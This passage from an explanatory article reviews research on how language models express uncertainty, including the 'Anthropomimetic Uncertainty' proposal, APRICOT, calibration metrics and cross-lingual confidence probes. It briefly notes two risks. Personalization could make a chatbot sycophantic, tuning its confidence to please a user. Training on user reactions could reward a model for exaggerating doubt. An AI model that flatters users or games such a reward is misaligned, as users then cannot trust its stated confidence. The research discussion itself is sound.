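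Faithful wording also doesn't prevent confident errors, as they acknowledge. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, the method will train it to sound certain.

For this reason, Ulmer and colleagues suggest judging expressions of uncertainty by how listeners act on them. A good hedge would lead people to accept right answers and check wrong ones. This measure comes closest to what users need, but training directly on it is risky. If users ignore mild hedges, the training would reward a model for exaggerating its doubt. Developers would also need to check that the wording still matches the model's confidence.

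The last direction is to study what affects trust besides uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, who found that subject matter, earlier interactions, warmth and humanlikeness also influence people. An experiment could vary warmth and hedging separately to see how much each changes users' reliance on right and wrong answers. The results would also help assess the main objection to the proposal, that sounding human might itself lead people to trust a model more than they should.

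### Which human habits should a model copy?

Ulmer and colleagues describe polite hedging and persuasive overstatement at length but give no rule for choosing which human habits a model should copy. Their summary of the proposal mentions consistent wording, personalization and explaining doubt, which suggests they don't want a model to flatter or bluff.

Ulmer and co-authors draw on Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, which leads to a workable rule that a model should copy a human habit if it helps the listener work out how confident the model is. Under this rule, a model should copy the habits of rounding and of choosing "almost certain" over "possible" when both are true, but not the habit of hedging more when speaking to a monarch.

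This rule has a drawback, because people also hedge for social reasons. Donkers and Ziegler (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Differ in Processing Uncertainty in Polarized Discourse*, had 122 people rate AI-generated social media posts about universal basic income. The more uncertainty people perceived in the posts, the less polarized the discussion seemed to them. Language models that rated the same posts did not show this link. A chatbot that hedged only to report probabilities might therefore sound harsher in an argument than a tactful person. It could still be tactful without pretending to doubt a fact, for example by acknowledging the other side's reasons.

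A second objection is that human wording changes with the situation, while Ulmer and co-authors want a model's wording to stay consistent and also adapt to each user. These demands are compatible if the model expresses the same confidence in similar words on every topic for any one user, but can use different words for different users. People do much the same when they speak plainly to a child and technically to a colleague.

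The arrangement breaks down when users pass answers on to other people. If the patient with the cough forwards the chatbot's reply to the specialist, the specialist may read "likely" differently than the patient does. Adding "about 60%" would solve most of the problem. Personalization could also make models more sycophantic, since a model that learns from a user's reactions may learn how confident that user likes answers to sound.

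### How people respond to signs of doubt

Ulmer and colleagues did not run a user study, so the claim that imitation would help people rests on other research. The most relevant experiment is a 2024 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker, statistically insignificant effects. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how accurate models were, and that rewording the explanations to reflect the models' confidence reduced this overestimation.

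These results support the proposal. But they also make the promise not to make models seem more human harder to keep, because the first-person hedge worked better and sounds more human.

Other signals of uncertainty can backfire. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty markings at different levels of detail. Marking individual tokens, the words or word fragments that a model generates, made people agree with the AI more without making them better at detecting errors. Relation-level marking, a more structured display, led people to click fewer links, do fewer web searches and report relying more on the AI. They seem to have treated the display as a substitute for checking. The study did not test how uncertainty is worded, but well-phrased hedges could plausibly have the same effect.

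Partial success carries a related danger, because once users rely on a chatbot's hedges, the remaining unhedged errors may do more damage than before. A convincing user study would have to run long enough for people to develop that reliance, and measure how many wrong answers they accepted as well as how much trust they reported.

### Two rival views

*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* treats stated confidence as a witness's testimony and tests that idea on a small scale. The study gave 30 image-classification items to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and added noise to the images or hid parts of them. It also challenged the model's answers in text and pressed it without offering real counter-evidence. The model gave specific visual reasons, but its stated confidence stayed near the maximum when the images became slightly worse.

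Thirty items are too few to establish how common this failure is, but it matters for the plan to have models explain their doubt, because a user who reads detailed reasons beside "95% sure" will assume that the two are connected. The abstract does not mention anthropomimetic uncertainty, but the two views are closer than they first appear, since testimony is a human practice and Ulmer and colleagues also want reasons and new notions of calibration. They say much less about how confidence should respond to counter-evidence, and their agenda would be better if it included this.

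Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, challenge the proposal's starting point. They found that 48% of research abstracts about language models contained at least one sentence describing systems in human terms by December 2024, up from just over 40% in January 2023. They argue that this way of thinking brings assumptions, including that conversations with a model work like conversations with a person. Chat interfaces encourage this assumption, although models often respond better to structured input. Ibrahim and Cheng would like more interfaces that show what a system can do, with suggested inputs and guided steps.

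Ibrahim and Cheng posted their paper five months before Ulmer and colleagues posted theirs, and published it at the main computational linguistics conference in July 2026. Their paper does not discuss verbalized uncertainty or respond to the proposal. They accept some human comparisons, want researchers to pursue both approaches, and recommend drawing on linguistics.

The main disagreement is about how far design can change users' expectations. Ulmer and colleagues largely take it as given that people see chatbots as human-like, while Ibrahim and Cheng think this is partly a product of the chat window. *U-Lens* (2026), an interface that helps people work through uncertain parts of long answers, offers some support for the second view. Its evaluation reports more efficient checking and less workload, but doesn't show that an interface works better than good wording. To test that, researchers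 could give two groups the same answers and confidence estimates, with the estimates written as human-like hedges for one group and shown in a separate display for the other, and compare how many errors each group caught.

So far, other researchers have cited the proposal more than they have disputed it. Eikema and colleagues cite it for the idea of fitting hedges to each user's understanding of probability words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) credits Ulmer and colleagues with finding that models put helpfulness and decisiveness before admitting doubt, though Ulmer and colleagues had largely drawn this point from earlier studies. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), on factuality indicators for chatbots, and *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) also list the paper in their references.

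## How the paper relates to Ulmer's work on calibration

Most of Dennis Ulmer's research on uncertainty deals with how to obtain a confidence score that people can rely on. "Anthropomimetic Uncertainty" deals mainly with how a model should convey that score. Both matter because carefully chosen hedges still mislead people if the score behind them is wrong, and a good score is of little use to someone who misreads it.

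### From scores to wording

In *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (2022), Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier studied programs that label words or sentences, in cases where training data is scarce. They trained eight kinds of model on English, Danish or Finnish text, varied the number of training examples, and compared the models' uncertainty on familiar and unfamiliar text. For Finnish, the unfamiliar text included poetry and hospital records. Pre-trained models and ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models, did best overall. Surprisingly, uncertainty scores on unfamiliar text sometimes got worse as they added training data.

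In his PhD thesis, *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, Ulmer (2024) suggests a possible reason. A network learns to keep the features of its input that help with the task and may discard those that would show the input is unfamiliar. If so, better wording could not fix the problem, because the model would have no sign of doubt to express.

The thesis is mostly about scores, but in it Ulmer also calls verbalized uncertainty at that stage "quite simplistic" and proposes the richness of human expressions as a guide for future research. He and his co-authors took up that suggestion about a year later in the 2025 paper.

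### APRICOT: predicting confidence from text alone

The thesis also covers APRICOT ("auxiliary prediction of confidence targets"), which Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*. APRICOT estimates a model's confidence from the question and answer alone, because companies often give outside developers access only to the text a model produces.

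A developer first asks the model thousands of questions with known answers and marks each response right or wrong. A small embedding model then turns each question into a list of numbers, so that similar questions get similar lists, and the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN uses these lists to group the questions. One cluster in the study held three questions about the number of fluid ounces in an imperial pint or part of one.

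The share of right answers in a cluster becomes the confidence target for every question in it. If the model gets six of eight similar questions right, the target for all eight is 0.75, including the two it got wrong. The developer trains a much smaller language model, DeBERTaV3, to predict the target from the text of the question and answer. Training minimizes the squared error, which for a prediction of 0.95 in this cluster would be (0.95 − 0.75)² = 0.04. To estimate confidence on a new question, the developer needs only the trained small model.

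Clusters are useful because a single answer is either right or wrong, while a confidence of 75% describes a group of answers. Ulmer and colleagues also trained a version on whether each answer was right, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was higher in all four tests.

The tests used two models, Vicuna v1.5 and GPT-3.5, and two question sets, TriviaQA and CoQA. The CoQA questions are about a given passage. As one baseline, the researchers asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. Besides ECE, they reported AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect AUROC is 1, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

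| Model and questions | ECE, stated percentage | ECE, APRICOT | AUROC, stated percentage | AUROC, APRICOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna v1.5, TriviaQA | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Vicuna v1.5, CoQA | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

APRICOT had the higher AUROC in all four tests and the lower ECE in three. GPT-3.5's excellent ECE on TriviaQA is misleading. It got 85% of those questions right. Ulmer explains in the thesis that the questions were too easy and that the model kept giving the same high confidence, which happened to match its accuracy. Both models are long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current chatbots can estimate whether their own answers are correct.

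Ulmer and colleagues suggested putting APRICOT's predicted confidence score into words or using it to adjust the answer, but they tested neither use. A developer could, for instance, send the model its draft answer with a score of 0.75 and ask for a version that sounds about that sure. "Anthropomimetic Uncertainty" addresses the choice of wording, and APRICOT could supply the confidence estimate to be worded.

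One of their additional tests casts doubt on what that estimate measures. When the small model saw only the question, its AUROC was still 0.70 to 0.74 and its ECE was at most about 0.07. It had evidently learned, at least in part, which kinds of question the larger model tends to get wrong. The training encourages this, since all questions in a cluster share a target whatever the answers were. Adding the answer still raised AUROC by about 0.1 in three of the four tests. This may be because most clusters were small. Many had only three questions, so each answer's own correctness made up a third of its target.

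### A good score can ignore the answer

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) show that a confidence score can do well on the usual measures even if it doesn't depend on the answer. They simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Each question had a difficulty d, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each answer to it was right with probability 1 − d. One estimator returned 1 − d for every answer to a question, and it had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

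The high AUROC comes from comparing answers to different questions. Easy questions produce most of the right answers and hard questions most of the wrong ones, so a score for difficulty separates them fairly well. With p = 1 − d, the scores of right answers have density 2p and those of wrong answers 2(1 − p), which gives

AUROC = ∫₀¹ 2p(2p − p²) dp = 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

The estimator assigns the same confidence to right and wrong answers to the same question. It is close to an ideal version of APRICOT's training target, which also measures how often the model is right on a given kind of question.

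Xia and colleagues therefore define three further properties, each with a small tolerance ε:

- Robustness: if a developer rewords the instructions and the answer keeps its meaning, the confidence changes by no more than ε.
- Stability: if the model answers the same prompt several times, answers with the same meaning get confidence scores within ε of each other.
- Sensitivity: answers with different meanings get confidence scores more than ε apart.

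They measure robustness and stability as 1 minus the average standard deviation of the scores. To measure sensitivity, they sort ten sampled answers to a question by meaning and compare the largest group with the smallest:

sensitivity = average of |Δ(largest, smallest) − Δ(largest, largest)|,

where Δ is the average difference in confidence between answers from the two groups named. If an estimator gives 0.9 to every answer in the largest group and 0.4 to every answer in the smallest, the sensitivity for that question is 0.5. The estimator based on difficulty scores 0.

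The researchers then tested ten methods on eleven language models and four sets of factual questions. In one, verbalized confidence, they asked the model how certain it was. Another used an auxiliary classifier much like APRICOT's small model, but trained on whether each answer was right instead of on cluster accuracy. The table compares both with P(True), the probability the model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether its answer is true. The figures are averages across models, and the ranges cover the four sets of questions.

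| Method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.15–0.61 | 0.60–0.66 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.03–0.08 |
| Auxiliary classifier | 0.06–0.10 | 0.60–0.78 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.06–0.07 |
| P(True) | 0.15–0.35 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.18–0.28 |

The high robustness and stability of verbalized confidence are less impressive than they look, because a model that always outputs "95%" would score a perfect 1 on both. When the researchers reworded the confidence request itself, such as by changing the scale or asking for phrases instead of numbers, robustness fell from 0.99 to 0.91. The stated confidence in the same answer therefore typically varied by about nine percentage points with the wording.

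The classifier was much better calibrated than verbalized confidence but hardly more sensitive. Xia and colleagues suggest that the answers in these datasets are too short to contribute much to the classifier's prediction. They did not test APRICOT with its original cluster targets. Those targets provide even less training signal for distinguishing between answers to the same question, so the original version would probably do no better.

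One of their examples shows how this would affect wording. They asked a Llama model which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. The classifier gave 0.87 to the wrong answer, "Convex", and 0.81 and 0.78 to "Concave lens" and "Concave". A chatbot that turned these scores into words would sound about equally sure of all three. The hedge could still show the user that the model usually does well on such questions. But if the user objected and the chatbot switched to the opposite answer, the hedge wouldn't help the user decide which answer to believe.

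The same example shows a weakness in the sensitivity measure. When the researchers asked the Llama model for its confidence, it gave 1.00 to the wrong answer, "Convex", and 0.00 to both right answers, but its sensitivity on this question was still a perfect 1. The definition is also too strict in some cases, since a model that finds two answers equally likely should give them equal confidence.

Another comparison partly answers this criticism. The researchers checked whether confidence changed more when exactly one of the two answers was right than when both were right or both wrong. Average sensitivity rose from 0.23 to 0.35 for P(True), but only from 0.084 to 0.089 for verbalized confidence and from 0.067 to 0.083 for the classifier. These small increases are more convincing evidence of a problem than the low overall sensitivity, though they still do not show whether the right answer got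 the higher score.

Xia and colleagues left out methods that judge confidence by how often repeated answers agree, because their own measures also rely on repeated answers. Their results therefore do not cover the kind of estimate that Eikema and colleagues used to train models to hedge. Agreement-based methods can fail in the same way, for instance by giving equal confidence to two conflicting answers that appear equally often.

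### Confidence across languages

APRICOT needs only text, but developers who can inspect a model's internal states have other options. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, tested whether a confidence score learned in one language works in others. They used a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts from the model's internal states whether an answer is right:

confidence = σ(v · Σₗ αₗhₗ + b).

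Here hₗ is the model's internal state at layer l, the learned weights αₗ determine how much each layer counts, v and b are also learned, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the probe on French questions and answers, then applied it unchanged to English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. They tested two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on two sets of questions, MKQA and an open-ended version of Global-MMLU.

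The table compares the probe with verbalized confidence for Qwen3. To get the verbalized confidence, the researchers asked the model in each language for a number from 0 to 100.

| Questions and language | ECE, verbalized | ECE, probe | AUROC, verbalized | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MKQA, Spanish | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| MKQA, Russian | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| MKQA, Japanese | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
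| Global-MMLU, Spanish | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Global-MMLU, Russian | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Global-MMLU, Japanese | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The probe's main apparent advantage, its lower calibration error, partly reflects how rarely Qwen3 was right. On MKQA, Qwen3 answered only 18% of the Spanish questions correctly, 13% of the Russian and 12% of the Japanese. A program that gave every answer a confidence of 0% would therefore have ECEs of 0.18, 0.13 and 0.12, slightly better than the probe's. AUROC is a fairer test here, and on that measure the probe clearly beat verbalized confidence only on MKQA in Spanish and Russian.

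The evidence that confidence transfers between languages is stronger. The probe's AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.75 in English and Polish, and it fell below 0.70 in only one of the ten tests on new languages, Japanese on MKQA. A probe trained on Japanese reached about 0.87 there, so Qwen3's internal states must have contained useful information about its Japanese answers that the French probe missed. Kyriakou and colleagues also found that removing the middle layers made the probe worse, which fits earlier findings that those layers represent meaning in a way partly shared across languages.

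The probe usually separated right from wrong answers better when it read the model's state at the end of the answer rather than the end of the question. This agrees with the results of Xia and colleagues, where a probe that read only the question had a sensitivity of 0. A probe that read the end of the answer was more sensitive but less stable. In the lens example, it gave 0.07 to "Concave lens" and 1.00 to "Concave". Kyriakou and colleagues did not measure sensitivity or stability, so their probe might have the same problem. They also tested only short answers, and mostly European languages with plenty of training data.

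### Progress on the research agenda

The two 2026 papers contribute to three of the seven research directions that Ulmer and colleagues proposed in "Anthropomimetic Uncertainty", in each case by obtaining or testing scores. Robustness and stability are ways to test consistency, sensitivity adds a measure beyond ordinary calibration, and the French probe extends confidence estimation to other languages.

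Both papers treat verbalized confidence mainly as a baseline in which the model states a number. Neither tests wording on users or addresses personalization, the choice between words and numbers, explanations of doubt, or other factors that affect trust.

Researchers could adapt the tests of Xia and colleagues to wording by checking whether a model keeps the same hedge when its answer is rephrased without changing the meaning, and changes the hedge when a right answer becomes a wrong one. A developer could use the French probe to estimate that a Spanish answer has a 60% chance of being right, but would still need ratings from Spanish speakers to know whether "probablemente" is the right word for that probability.
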